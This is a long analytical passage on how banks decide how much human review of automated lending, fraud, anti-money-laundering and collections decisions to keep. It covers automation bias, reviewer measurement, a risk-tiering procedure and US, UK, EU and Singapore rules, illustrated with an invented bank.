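Automation bias is the tendency to accept a computer's output without enough scrutiny. In a 2023 experiment, Thomas Dratsch and colleagues showed 27 radiologists mammograms alongside suggested classifications that supposedly came from an AI system. The least experienced radiologists classified about 80% of cases correctly when the suggestion was right and about 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82% and 46%. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) point out in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that the European Union's AI Act, which requires human oversight of high-risk systems, mentions automation bias by name.

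Gaudeul and colleagues saw the opposite tendency, algorithm aversion, in which people reject a computer's advice even when it is good. A bank can't fix either tendency simply by encouraging the other. If it tells underwriters to trust the model less, they will override more of its good recommendations as well as more of its bad ones, unless they can tell the two apart.

Reviewers find it harder to catch a model's mistakes as those mistakes get rarer. In a 2005 experiment, Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner asked people to search cluttered images for tools, a task similar to baggage screening. People missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30% when only one image in 100 did.

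Rare errors also leave more correct recommendations for a reviewer to spoil. Let *e* be the share of recommendations that are wrong, *d* the share of wrong ones that the reviewer corrects, and *f* the share of right ones that the reviewer changes by mistake. Review reduces the number of errors only if

*e* × *d* > (1 − *e*) × *f*

Suppose an underwriter at the invented bank checks 3,000 recommendations a year, of which 4% are wrong. Correcting 40% of the 120 wrong ones would remove 48 errors, but changing 3% of the 2,880 right ones would add about 86. To reduce the total number of errors, the underwriter must change fewer than 1.7% of the right recommendations. If the model's error rate falls to 1%, that limit drops to 0.4%. A reviewer who removed more errors than they added when the model was poor can therefore add more than they remove once it improves, even while working the same way.

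Reviewers also need time. The bank's underwriters used to handle 13 or 14 applications a day, which left about half an hour for each. If the bank asked them to check 60 recommendations a day, they would have seven or eight minutes for each. They could still notice a caretaker with an income of £310,000, but they would rarely have time to phone an employer. They would lose access to knowledge from outside the data, which was lenders' main advantage over the model in the Costello experiment.

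An underwriter who approves a loan against the model's advice may also have to explain the decision to a manager if the borrower defaults, whereas one who followed the model's recommendation can blame the model. Costello and colleagues found that some lenders needed senior managers' approval to depart from a recommendation. In follow-up interviews, participants in Gaudeul and colleagues' study put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness. They also wanted clearer guidance on when to override the model and feedback on whether their decisions had been right.

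### Whether required review can do harm

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), Ben Green examined 41 such policies and argued that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight required. The requirement can then make things worse, because a promise of human oversight makes a flawed system look safe enough to adopt and lets the agency and its supplier avoid responsibility when the system causes harm. Green wants agencies to justify using an algorithm at all and to show evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public would then have a say before the agency could adopt the algorithm.

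The lending studies partly answer the objection. People improved on the model's recommendations when they had information of their own, and feedback could help them learn which of their overrides were mistakes. These findings are compatible with Green's proposal, which calls for evidence about oversight and doesn't rule oversight out. The objection is strongest against a bank that uses its reviewers to justify tolerating a poorly tested model without knowing how many errors they catch.

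Regulators emphasize different things. Insurance Journal's *Bank CEOs’ AI Obsession Collides With Warning From Watchdogs* (2026) reported that in May 2026 the European Banking Authority was meeting national authorities to make sure that bankers adequately oversee work done by AI, including repetitive office tasks. For generative AI, the officials quoted that month in *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool* prioritized responsibility for the whole process over checks on individual outputs. A bank can satisfy both sets of officials if it keeps reviewers where they help and makes one manager answerable for whether the whole process works, including the human review.

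### Measuring the reviewers

The easiest figure for a bank to collect is the override rate, the share of recommendations that reviewers change. It is hard to interpret on its own, because a low rate could mean that the model is good or that reviewers are not reading the files. Suppose two underwriters each review 3,000 recommendations in a year, including 60 in which the bank has planted an error.

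| Measure | Underwriter A | Underwriter B |
|---|---|---|
| Override rate | 6% | 6% |
| Planted errors found | 48 of 60 (80%) | 15 of 60 (25%) |
| Loans approved against the model's advice that borrowers repaid | 94 of 100 | 88 of 100 |
| Typical time per case | 28 minutes | 6 minutes |

The two underwriters have the same override rate, but Underwriter A finds over three times as many planted errors. Airports use a similar test, in which software adds images of weapons to X-rays of real bags. The bank has to remove its planted cases before they affect a customer, and it should plant few enough that reviewers don't become unusually alert. The test covers only the kinds of error the bank thought to plant.

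The share of overrides that proved right needs more careful interpretation. Of the 100 loans Underwriter B approved against the model's advice, 88 were repaid. The bank earns £600 on a repaid loan and loses £6,000 on a default, so those 100 loans lost £19,200, while Underwriter A's 100 loans made £20,400. The bank breaks even when about 91% of loans are repaid, and with only 100 loans, luck can easily move the repayment rate by 3 percentage points in either direction. The bank should therefore combine several years of loans before it concludes much about one person from repayments. The gap between the two underwriters in catching planted errors is too large to put down to luck.

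Refusals need a different standard. If an underwriter refuses 100 applicants whom the model would have approved, the bank gains if more than about nine would have defaulted, even though most would have repaid. But the bank never sees which refused applicants would have defaulted, which is the selective-labels problem again. It can instead ask a second underwriter to judge the same files without seeing the earlier decisions, though the two may agree because they share a prejudice.

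Time per case is best read alongside the other measures. Six minutes might be enough for an experienced underwriter, but Underwriter B also missed three-quarters of the planted errors. The bank can use these figures to decide which cases are worth sending to a person, and can add to the figures later by checking samples of completed decisions.

In a 2026 study by Risk.net's benchmarking service, only one bank in five used tools to formally monitor how well its human-in-the-loop controls for generative AI worked, according to WatersTechnology's *Few banks formally evaluate GenAI human-in-the-loop controls*. Those that did included four of the six global systemically important banks that answered (banks so large that their failure could damage the world's financial system) and two challenger banks, which are newer competitors to the established ones. These four banks and two challengers tracked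 figures such as hit rates, errors detected and cases that reviewers escalated. If they make up the one in five, only about 30 banks answered, so the result is a rough guide.

Many banks would find it hard to start measuring how well their reviewers catch a model's mistakes. A third of banks keep no logs for their generative AI models, according to a summary of the research series that accompanies *From gatekeeper to coach*, a Risk.net article on model-risk teams. Without logs, a bank can't show a second reviewer what the first one saw, or work out afterwards which errors the first one missed.

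## Deciding how much human review to remove

A bank that knows how many errors its reviewers catch still has to choose which decisions need a reviewer. It should make this choice separately for each use and before it automates anything, because afterwards the experienced reviewers may have left and the bank will have spent the savings.

In *AI and the future of retail financial services*, a review for the FCA, Mills (2026) expects firms to automate more of the tasks that are routine and easy to reverse, and to keep stronger controls on actions that involve large sums or matter a great deal to a customer. This principle is sensible, but two teams could apply it to the same system and reach different answers, so a bank needs a written procedure.

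### Classifying a use before automating it

The bank first writes down the exact action it wants to automate. A fraud score could trigger a ten-minute hold on a payment or the closure of an account, and these need different amounts of review even if the same model produces the score. The bank should also write down what the system may not do, such as hold a payment for longer than ten minutes.

Staff then answer seven questions about the action.

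- Consequence: what does one wrong decision cost, and who bears the cost? The bank should count harm to customers as well as to itself, and should consider both acting wrongly and wrongly failing to act.
- Reversibility: how quickly can the bank undo a mistake, and what harm remains afterwards?
- Volume: how many decisions would a single fault affect each day?
- Speed: how much time passes before the decision takes effect?
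- Explainability: could staff give a customer or a reviewer the real reasons?
- Autonomy: does the system propose an action or carry it out, and what can it do without asking?
- Complaint: if the decision is wrong, will anyone notice and tell the bank?

The last question matters because complaints limit how long a fault can run. A rough estimate of the damage is

decisions per day × share spoiled × days until someone stops the fault × lasting harm per error

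The loan-model fault described earlier would cost the invented bank £7.2 million over a year, but £600,000 if the bank stopped it after a month.

Suppose the bank also handles a million card payments a day, and a fault wrongly holds one in 1,000. Complaints from cardholders might expose the fault within two hours, after about 80 wrongly held payments. Suppose too that a model sorting 50,000 money-laundering alerts a year wrongly closes 1% of them, or about two per working day. If nobody notices until an audit three years later, the bank will have missed 1,500 cases. The alert system makes mistakes hundreds of times more slowly than the card system, but makes far more of them before anyone stops it.

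Many organisations would score each answer from 1 to 5 and take the average, but this can hide the difference between these two systems. In the example below, 5 is the most worrying score.

| | Card-payment hold | Closing an alert |
|---|---|---|
| Consequence | 2 | 5 |
| Difficulty of reversing | 1 | 3 |
| Volume | 5 | 2 |
| Speed | 5 | 1 |
| Difficulty of explaining | 4 | 2 |
| Autonomy | 5 | 5 |
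| Chance that nobody complains | 1 | 5 |
| Average | 3.3 | 3.3 |

It is safer to start with how much harm a mistake could do and whether the bank could undo it. If a mistake could do serious harm that the bank can't undo, a person should approve each action. If the harm is moderate, the system can decide clear cases and refer doubtful ones to a person. If the harm is small and the bank can reverse it quickly, the system can act alone while a person monitors the results.

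The bank should then use the other answers to adjust this starting point. It should move a use up a level if errors would go unnoticed, or if it has to justify decisions that its staff can't explain. It should monitor high-volume uses more closely, because a single fault does more damage, and set hard limits on what more autonomous systems can do. If a system has to act too quickly for human review, the bank should limit the action until it can tolerate the errors, for example by shortening a hold or lowering the largest sum the system can move.

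The bank should also check that a reviewer would help. People improved on models mainly when they had information the models lacked. If a reviewer would see only the model's data, without enough time to read it carefully, an approval step mostly adds cost and delay. The bank would do better to give reviewers more information or automate a less harmful action.

### Applying the procedure to four systems

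| | Short card-payment hold | Small-loan decision | Closing a money-laundering alert | Collections action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm from one error | A delayed purchase, or a stolen payment | A lost customer or a default; a refused applicant may borrow elsewhere at a higher rate | A crime goes unreported | Anything from an unwanted text to a court claim |
| Can the bank undo it? | Within minutes | Partly, if the applicant returns | It can reopen the alert, but the money may have gone | A text does little harm; a court judgment is hard to undo |
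| Time for review | Seconds | Hours or days | Days | Days |
| Who would complain? | The cardholder, at once | Some refused applicants | Almost nobody | Fewer people than have cause to |
| Level of review | On the loop | In the loop for doubtful cases, on the loop for the rest | In the loop at first | On the loop for reminders, in the loop for harsher steps |

An employee who reviews a held card payment usually has no information beyond the model's inputs, but the cardholder knows whether they made the payment. The bank can therefore text the cardholder and release the payment if they confirm it. Staff would then need to handle only the cases where the cardholder doesn't reply or denies making the payment. This arrangement suits a short hold. If the system could also freeze the account, a mistake might stop someone paying their rent, so the bank would have to classify the freeze separately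 from the hold.

For loans, the case for human review depends on whether the model approved or refused the applicant. A £25 review of an approval pays for itself if it prevents one default in every 240 reviews, as calculated earlier. A review of a refusal recovers at most £600, so to break even reviewers would have to find one good customer in every 24 refusals, without approving any bad ones. They are more likely to manage this with applicants close to the cut-off than with those who have very poor scores. The bank can let the model decide clear approvals and refusals and send doubtful cases to underwriters, with enough time to phone an employer or ask for a missing document. It should also offer a human review to any refused applicant who asks for one.

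When a bank wrongly closes a money-laundering alert, it is unlikely to hear a complaint, because the criminal benefits and the victims don't know the alert existed. Investigators should therefore approve every closure at first. Meanwhile, the bank can record the model's decisions without showing them to the investigators, then compare them with the investigators' own. If the model would have closed hardly any alerts that investigators found suspicious, the bank can let it close the lowest-risk group. The bank should still send a random share of that group to investigators so that it keeps learning whether the closures are right. Even then, the comparison is imperfect, because investigators miss some crimes too.

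The bank should decide separately for each collections action whether a person must approve it. A system can send a reminder or offer more time to pay without approval. A person should approve a court claim, a sale of the debt or any step that adds charges. A person should also review cases with signs of bereavement, illness or serious financial trouble, since these customers may be the least able to complain. Otherwise, a model that estimates only the chance of payment could lead the bank to put the most pressure on people who are easily frightened, because pressure works best on them.

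### Who decides and who owns the result

Each use should have one named owner in the business that benefits from it. At the invented bank, the head of personal lending proposes how much review the loan system needs and answers for the results, including the underwriters' decisions and the supplier's mistakes. But the head of lending gains from a £3 million saving and so has a reason to understate the risk. The model-risk team should therefore be able to raise the classification, and only someone senior to both, such as the chief risk officer, should be able to overrule the team. Neither the developers nor an outside supplier should set the level of review.

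The owner signs a record of the seven answers, the chosen level of review, the evidence that reviewers help at that level, and the changes that would reopen the decision, such as a new supplier, a jump in volume or a proposal to use the score for another purpose. If the bank starts offering larger loans and the cost of a default rises from £6,000 to £15,000, a £25 review pays for itself if one review in 600 prevents a default, rather than one in 240. Underwriters should then review more applications.

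*Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, an opinion article in American Banker, suggests that a bank should be able to name the person responsible for each AI agent without making a phone call. This test works equally well for a loan model. In the United Kingdom, the Senior Managers Regime makes named executives accountable to regulators for their areas of the business. No firm that contributed to the Mills Review wanted to change this approach, but many were working out how to comply with it as they automate.

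### American guidance on model risk

US federal guidance on model risk doesn't state how many decisions a person must review. For 15 years, the main document was SR 11-7, issued in 2011 by the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks. SR 11-7 called for independent validation and a review of each model at least once a year.

The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), or SR 26-2, replaced it on 17 April 2026, along with a 2021 statement about models used against money laundering. The OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation issued the same guidance. The OCC's accompanying bulletin, *Model Risk Management* (2026), also withdrew the OCC's handbook on model risk and its 1997 guidance on credit-scoring models.

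Under SR 26-2, a model's materiality depends on its purpose and its exposure (how much its output affects business decisions). A bank might measure exposure by the size of the loan portfolio. If it judges a model immaterial, it may only need to list the model and watch for changes that would make it material. More material models warrant more rigorous oversight. SR 26-2 also drops the fixed yearly review, so the timing of validation now depends on the model and how often it changes.

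The guidance keeps the idea of effective challenge, in which experts criticise a model and get it changed where necessary. They need enough independence to stay objective and enough standing in the organisation to bring about changes, so a junior validator who finds a fault but can't delay the launch doesn't qualify.

Materiality is a useful guide to how much checking a model needs, but it doesn't always reflect harm to customers. SR 26-2 defines model risk by its adverse financial consequences, whereas the 2011 definition referred to adverse consequences in general. A collections model for a few thousand small debts might barely affect a large bank's profits and still cause people to be wrongly taken to court. The tiering procedure therefore takes into account whom each error harms.

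The agencies expect the guidance to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, though it may apply to smaller ones that rely heavily on complex models. It excludes generative and agentic AI, and its definition of a model leaves out simple arithmetic and fixed rules without a statistical, economic or financial theory behind them. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell counts this narrower definition among the main changes. The invented bank's default model would meet the definition, but its rule against lending to anyone whose instalments exceed a fixed share of income probably wouldn't, even though a mistake in that rule could turn away thousands of people.

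SR 26-2 is not binding, and the agencies state that they won't criticise a bank merely for failing to comply with it. In a footnote, they add that they may still act against violations of law, or against unsafe or unsound practices that result from poor management of model risk. A bank therefore can't use the guidance to excuse a loan model that is causing serious losses.

### The OCC's framework for examiners

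The OCC's *Super Intelligence* (2026), published on 4 November as Bulletin 2026-54, introduced a framework for examiners who assess how banks use AI. Following a September 2026 executive order, the OCC now calls artificial intelligence "Super Intelligence" (SI). The term covers ordinary systems as well as very capable ones.

The OCC suggests classifying a use by its potential consequences, the transfer of agency (how much power to act the bank hands over) and how much human oversight it has, rather than by how sophisticated the technology is. A simple rules-based agent that can start transactions may be riskier than an advanced model that only drafts internal documents. The simple agent might not meet SR 26-2's definition of a model, so a bank that sorts its systems by that definition alone could overlook the riskier one.

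Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) lists further factors, including reversibility, explainability, the sensitivity of the data and dependence on other systems. It also says the framework separates human-in-the-loop from human-on-the-loop controls, and that a bank may choose between them according to the consequences, autonomy, reversibility and volume of the use. The OCC suggests that boards and senior managers identify accountable executives and an owner for each use.

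The framework covers credit decisions, payments and fraud detection, but the OCC considers it more applicable to generative and agentic systems, because the April guidance already deals with other models. According to Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026), the framework sets no expectations for banks, and they don't have to assess themselves against it. Examiners are to tailor their work to the materiality of each use. A bank will still want to read the framework, because it shapes the questions examiners ask.

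### Reasons for refusing credit

American law gives banks less discretion once they refuse someone a loan. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B, a lender must generally notify an applicant of its decision within 30 days of receiving a completed application. If it refuses a consumer, it must either give the specific principal reasons or tell the consumer about the right to request them. It isn't enough to say that the applicant failed to reach the required score or didn't meet the bank's internal standards.

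Lenders must give reasons for refusing credit whether a person or a model made the decision. This duty doesn't require human review, but it limits which models a bank can use without review. The official commentary on Regulation B requires lenders to disclose the factors that actually led to the refusal, even if the applicant won't see how they relate to creditworthiness. A bank that can't reliably identify those factors shouldn't let the model refuse applicants.

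The commentary accepts more than one way to choose the reasons for a refusal. A lender can compare each part of the applicant's score with the average among people who only just passed, or with the average among all applicants. The two comparisons can give different reasons for the same refusal, just as SHAP can when an analyst changes the reference case. The bank should choose one method before launch and use it consistently, so that staff can't pick whichever reason is least likely to provoke a complaint.

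The duty also covers some decisions about existing customers, such as cutting the credit limit on an account in good standing. It generally doesn't cover action the bank takes because a customer has fallen behind on the account. The bank may therefore tell customers in collections less about why it chose a harsh step than it tells applicants about why it refused them a loan. This is another reason to have a person approve such steps.

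### Rules in the United Kingdom

The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, set out its expectations for model risk in supervisory statement SS1/23. The statement has applied since May 2024 to banks with permission to use their own models to calculate regulatory capital. Its five principles cover identifying and classifying models, governance, model development and use, independent validation, and measures to reduce model risk.

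SS1/23 asks banks to tier models by materiality and complexity, and complexity can include how hard a model is to explain. It also asks them to name a senior manager with overall responsibility for model risk management. Unlike the American guidance, it asks banks to consider similar controls for fixed decision rules that materially affect the business. If the invented lender followed SS1/23, it would therefore look at its affordability rule as well as its default model.

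Data protection law more directly limits how far a bank can remove people from decisions. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced the UK's version of the European restriction on automated decisions, and the new rules took effect in February 2026. A bank can now make significant decisions about people without meaningful human involvement in more circumstances, but tighter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive data, such as health information. The bank must tell people about such decisions, let them give their side, and provide a way to contest the decision and get a person to intervene.

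A loan refusal would normally count as significant. If the invented bank automated every decision and 2% of applicants asked for a human review, underwriters would have 2,400 cases a year, fewer than one underwriter used to handle. At £25 each, the reviews would cost £60,000. The bank could easily afford this, but it would need to keep someone with the skill and authority to reverse the model's decisions. A clerk who simply confirms those decisions wouldn't provide meaningful involvement.

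Mills describes a spectrum of autonomy with five human roles. An operator uses AI as a tool, and a collaborator plans and acts with it. A consultant gives guidance while the AI does more of the planning. An approver authorises key actions that the system has prepared, and an observer monitors a system that acts within agreed limits. At the invented bank, people would be observers for card holds and clear loan cases, and approvers for alert closures and court claims. Because the spectrum only describes these roles, the bank still has to judge which one suits each type of decision.

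The Mills review, published in July 2026, concluded that the UK's regulatory framework remained sound. Mills recommended that the FCA monitor the move to more autonomous systems and adapt its framework, but left the FCA's board and executives to decide on each recommendation. The review therefore created no new duties for banks, though it suggests where British regulation may go.

### Rules in the European Union

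Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a solely automated decision that has legal or similarly significant effects. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. When a bank relies on the contract or consent exception, it must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express their view and contest the decision.

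Having an employee make the final decision may not be enough for a lender to avoid Article 22. In one case, a woman whom a lender had refused asked the German credit bureau SCHUFA for details of her score. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied information and that lenders made the decisions. In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender drew strongly on it.

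The ruling concerned a score from an outside bureau, but it shows why an employee's formal approval is a weak safeguard. If an employee refuses nearly everyone below a certain score without looking further, the score effectively determines the outcome. In February 2025, the same court held in a case involving Dun & Bradstreet Austria that people must receive an intelligible explanation, not just a formula, of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data.

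The EU's AI Act classes systems that assess people's creditworthiness, such as the small-loan model, as high-risk. It exempts systems that detect financial fraud, such as a model that only holds suspicious card payments. The Act doesn't list money-laundering alerts among its credit uses. A collections model could fall into the credit category if it assesses creditworthiness, so the bank should look at what the model does rather than which department owns it.

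Under the EU AI Act, a company that develops a high-risk system must manage its risks, check its data, keep technical documentation and design it so that people can oversee it. A bank that uses the system must monitor it, keep its logs and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Before first using a system for credit scoring, the bank must also assess its effects on people's fundamental rights. A bank that builds its own model has both sets of duties. The Act doesn't require a person to approve every loan, but overseers must be able to disregard or reverse an output and stop the system.

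The digital omnibus, a package of amendments meant to simplify EU technology law, postponed these duties from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The delay doesn't affect Article 22, so a bank that automates loan refusals already has to offer human intervention.

### Singapore's guidelines

The Monetary Authority of Singapore issued its guidelines on AI risk management on 7 October 2026. They apply to all financial institutions and all forms of AI, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management*. The requirements for oversight and risk management systems take effect on 7 October 2027, and those for life-cycle controls and the firm's own capabilities take effect a year later.

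The authority had consulted on a draft from November 2025 to January 2026, as Rahmat Lim's *MAS consults on proposed Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Risk Management* (2025) reports. Under the draft, firms would judge each use of AI by its impact, its complexity and how heavily they rely on it. Reliance matters as well as portfolio size, because a small system that nobody checks may need more attention than a large one that only advises. Before the final version, Fintech News Singapore reported that the guidelines would cover agentic AI and that the authority wanted firms to apply them in proportion to the risk. Singapore thus expects firms to manage agents under the same guidelines as other AI, whereas SR 26-2 excludes agents.

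### Whether lighter guidance leaves gaps

Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, has argued for the American approach. In *Artificial Intelligence in the Financial System* (2026), she said that supervisors had stretched the old guidance beyond its original purpose and that fast-changing technologies may need a different approach. In *Opening Remarks on Sound Practices for Artificial Intelligence* (2026), she added that the strength of the controls should depend on how a bank actually uses AI and how material that use is.

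Matching controls to risk can free up scarce expertise. Suppose a bank has 200 models and enough staff to validate 20 a year. If it treats them all alike, it will validate each model once every ten years. If it validates the ten most material models every year, it can validate ten of the other 190 each year and will take 19 years to get through them all. This is a better use of staff if the bank has classified its models correctly, but a dangerous model with a low rating could go unchecked for up to 19 years.

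The American Banker article accepts that SR 11-7 was a poor fit for language models, but objects that the agencies excluded generative and agentic AI without providing a replacement. It also objects that SR 26-2 does not specify who governs the consequences when one agent passes a mistake to another. That criticism is fair for agents but would go too far for conventional models, since SR 26-2 recommends identifying the individuals responsible for development, validation and monitoring.

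The article also cites a finding by the Government Accountability Office, Congress's audit agency, that SR 11-7 was legally a rule even though the agencies called it guidance. The finding concerned a law that requires agencies to submit rules to Congress. It doesn't show that SR 11-7 bound banks as a regulation does, and a bank can learn little from it about how examiners will apply SR 26-2.

Other critics worry about enforcement. Pape (2026) reports in *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system* that state attorneys general want Congress to move in the opposite direction from the federal agencies that left agentic AI out of their guidance. According to Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks*, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee urged regulators to scrap recent policies that make it harder for them to criticise banks. The senator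 was mainly concerned about AI-enabled threats, but the policies could also make it harder for an examiner to challenge a bank that has given a loan model too low a rating.

Harker thinks examiners have some of the tools they need even without new rules (*Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI*, 2026). Stanley argues that banks must manage the risks even without regulatory guidance (*Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction*, 2026). Both points are compatible with Bowman's position, because a bank that chooses its own controls still has to show that they work. Banks have less freedom in lending than in most other uses of AI. Bowman acknowledged that using AI in credit decisions raises more substantial legal compliance challenges than other uses (*Responsible innovation and financial inclusion*, 2026).

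State regulators, which supervise about 79% of American banks, may fill part of the gap for smaller banks. Pape's *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (2026) reports that the regulators' umbrella group has published questions, document lists and risk tiers that examiners may use. Internationally, *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, a June 2026 consultation report from the Financial Stability Board (FSB), proposes 12 practices, including assessing materiality and arranging human oversight. The FSB doesn't intend them as an international standard. The Asian Banker's *Financial Stability Board points banks towards AI monitoring AI* reports that the limits of human review at scale shaped the FSB's advice on oversight.

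American guidance leaves a fairly small gap for conventional loan models, because SR 26-2 still covers them and the law still requires banks to give reasons for refusals. The gap is wider for agents and for simple rules that trigger serious actions, because a bank may leave them out of its model inventory. A bank can close much of the gap by applying the seven questions to every automated action, whatever the technology.

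Banks will probably have to explain to regulators how much human review they remove. PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026) reported in June that American examiners had begun asking about AI during routine examinations. By October, banking regulators were stepping up their efforts to contain the risks, according to *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* (Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes, 2026). An examiner who asks why nobody reviews a certain kind of decision will expect a reason that was written down before the launch and names the person responsible for it.

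## Reviewing the design and testing it before launch

Before a bank lets a system act without human review, it needs evidence from a design review that the system is fit for its stated purpose. At the invented bank, the model-risk team works through eight steps, starting with those that take the least work, so that it can refuse a bad design before anyone spends months testing it.

| Step | Question | Evidence wanted | Ground for refusal |
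|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Purpose | What may the system decide, and what may it not? | A list of permitted and forbidden uses | Other departments can use the scores without permission |
| 2. Target | What do the labels measure? | A reading of 100 files with each label | The label misses much of the loss, or reflects the bank's own conduct |
| 3. Data | Do past loans resemble future applications? | Old applications rebuilt from archives; outcomes for some people the bank would have refused | Some inputs date from after the decision, or the system would approve people the bank knows nothing about |
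| 4. Simpler model | Is the gain worth the opacity? | The same test for both models, in pounds | The gain may not cover the extra cost |
| 5. Hard tests | Does the model work in unfamiliar conditions? | Results for later periods, subgroups and altered inputs | The model fails a limit that the team set beforehand |
| 6. Fairness | Would another model do the job and disadvantage fewer people? | Approval rates by group; a search for alternatives | The bank can't justify rejecting a fairer model |
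| 7. Supplier | Can the bank test what it can't see? | Results on its own recent loans; the contract | The supplier can change the model without notice |
| 8. Whole system | Who will correct what underwriters used to correct? | A log of their corrections; trials of the full chain | A common correction has no replacement |

The European Central Bank (ECB), which supervises the euro area's largest banks, addresses much of this review and testing in its guide to internal models. The ECB (2025) clarified how banks may use machine learning when it revised the guide in July 2025, and the ECB (2026) updated the guide the following June. The guide concerns models that banks use to calculate regulatory capital, but under EU rules banks are also expected to use those models' estimates when they approve loans.

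British banks have less detail to work from. On 19 October 2026 the FCA published *AI in financial services* (2026), a set of examples of good and poor practice drawn from its supervision, contact with industry and testing programmes. LawFuel's *FCA Issues Guidance for Firms on Their Use of AI* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Latham & Watkins, lists three themes: operational resilience, governance, and the Consumer Duty, which obliges firms to aim for good outcomes for retail customers. The lawyers advise firms to compare each use of AI with the examples and keep evidence of how they meet the FCA's expectations.

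Other lawyers disagree about how much the examples help. Rundle (2026), in *BCLP lawyer David Rundle*, complains that they do little to clarify what the regulator expects. Yet Law360 UK's *FCA Poised To Crack Down On Industry-Wide AI Failings* reports that lawyers warn the FCA has found failings at more than 200 firms and may act on them. A bank in this position should set its own pass marks and record why it chose them.

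### Purpose and forbidden uses

The Federal Reserve's revised guidance puts a clear statement of purpose at the start of development, because the choice of data, methods and tests depends on that purpose. The invented bank might write that the system estimates the chance of default on an unsecured personal loan of £1,000 to £12,000 and may approve, decline or refer the application.

The list of forbidden uses takes more thought. Marketing staff will eventually want to use the scores to choose which customers receive loan offers. The model was trained on people who had asked for a loan, and people who had no plans to borrow until the bank wrote to them may behave differently. Using the scores to set credit limits raises a similar problem, because the bank needs to know how a customer would cope with a larger debt. The Federal Reserve warns that even a sound, accurate model can carry high risk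 if a bank misuses it.

The team should check who can read the scores, because a document won't stop another department, such as marketing, from getting them. It should reject the design if other departments can read the scores without the owner's permission.

### What "default" means in the data

Regulators usually consider a borrower to be in default after 90 days of arrears, or earlier if the bank thinks the borrower is unlikely to pay. The developers must still decide how long to track each loan. Suppose they label a loan as a default if the borrower falls 90 days behind in the first 12 months, because this lets them use recent data. But the bank's loans run for two years, and half of all defaults happen in the second year, so the label misses them.

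An applicant with a 6% chance of default in the first year then has about a 12% chance over the whole loan. At 6%, the bank expects to make 0.94 × £600 − 0.06 × £6,000, or £204. At 12%, it expects to lose £192. The model could estimate the chance of default in the first year perfectly and still approve thousands of loans that lose money. The team therefore tells the developers to count defaults over the full two years, although they then can't use loans less than two years old.

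Labels also depend on how the bank treated its customers. During the pandemic, British lenders gave millions of borrowers payment holidays and generally didn't report the skipped payments as missed. Many people who were struggling in 2020 and 2021 therefore look like reliable borrowers in the data. Fraud labels usually show which payments cardholders disputed, so they miss small thefts that cardholders never noticed and include some purchases that cardholders made themselves.

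The team can read 100 files with each label and count how many it would have labelled differently. If the count is high, better modelling won't help, because the model will just learn to predict the wrong labels more accurately.

### Leaks and flukes in the data

Leakage occurs when training data contain information the bank couldn't have had when it made the decision. For example, developers might take borrowers' phone numbers from today's customer database. People in arrears often change their numbers, so a recent change of number would predict default very well in tests but be of little use for new applications. To find such leaks, the team can rebuild 200 old applications from records archived at the time and compare every field with the training data.

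Other patterns arise by chance. *Derisking machine learning and artificial intelligence*, by McKinsey, which sells model validation, describes an institution whose automated modelling software identified certain letter sequences in product applications as predictors of fraud. The software had tried so many inputs that some were bound to predict fraud well by luck, even on data it hadn't trained on. The validators should therefore keep a final test set of loans that the developers never see.

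McKinsey also describes a bank whose random-forest model for detecting money laundering gave more weight to customers' occupations than to their countries, although country was the better predictor. Random forests tend to favour inputs with many different values, and there are more occupations than countries. A second model of a different type, often called a challenger, can expose this kind of error because it is unlikely to share the same bias.

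The team also compares past borrowers with the people it expects to apply. If most new applicants will come from a price-comparison website that accounted for only 5% of past loans, good results on past loans are weak evidence of how well the system will assess them. The bank could approve the system only for existing customers until it has evidence about other applicants.

### Applicants the bank turned down

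The data also lack outcomes for people the bank refused. This selective-labels problem gets worse when the bank removes its underwriters, because they decided whose outcomes the bank would see.

Suppose 5,000 applicants a year have two missed payments on their record. Underwriters phone them and approve the 1,000 with a convincing explanation, such as a stay in hospital. Of those 1,000, 60 default, or 6%. The model's training data doesn't include the phone calls, so it learns that applicants with two missed payments have a 6% chance of default. If the bank lets the model decide alone, the model will approve all 5,000.

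At a 6% default rate, the bank would expect a profit of about £1 million on these loans. But if 15% of the other 4,000 defaulted, there would be 660 defaults in total, or 13.2%, and the bank would lose about £1.4 million. Ordinary tests wouldn't reveal the problem, because underwriters had also approved everyone who received the test loans.

Lenders have long tried to fill the gap with reject inference, which means estimating how refused applicants would have behaved. One method gives more weight to approved borrowers who resemble refused applicants. In this example, it would count each of the 1,000 borrowers five times and still arrive at a default rate of 6%. Another method assumes that refused applicants are riskier than similar approved ones by some multiple, which the developers guess. The bank breaks even at a default rate of about 9%. A multiple of 1.5 puts the rate for the whole group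 at 8.4%, so the loans look profitable, but a multiple of 2 puts it at 10.8%, so they look unprofitable.

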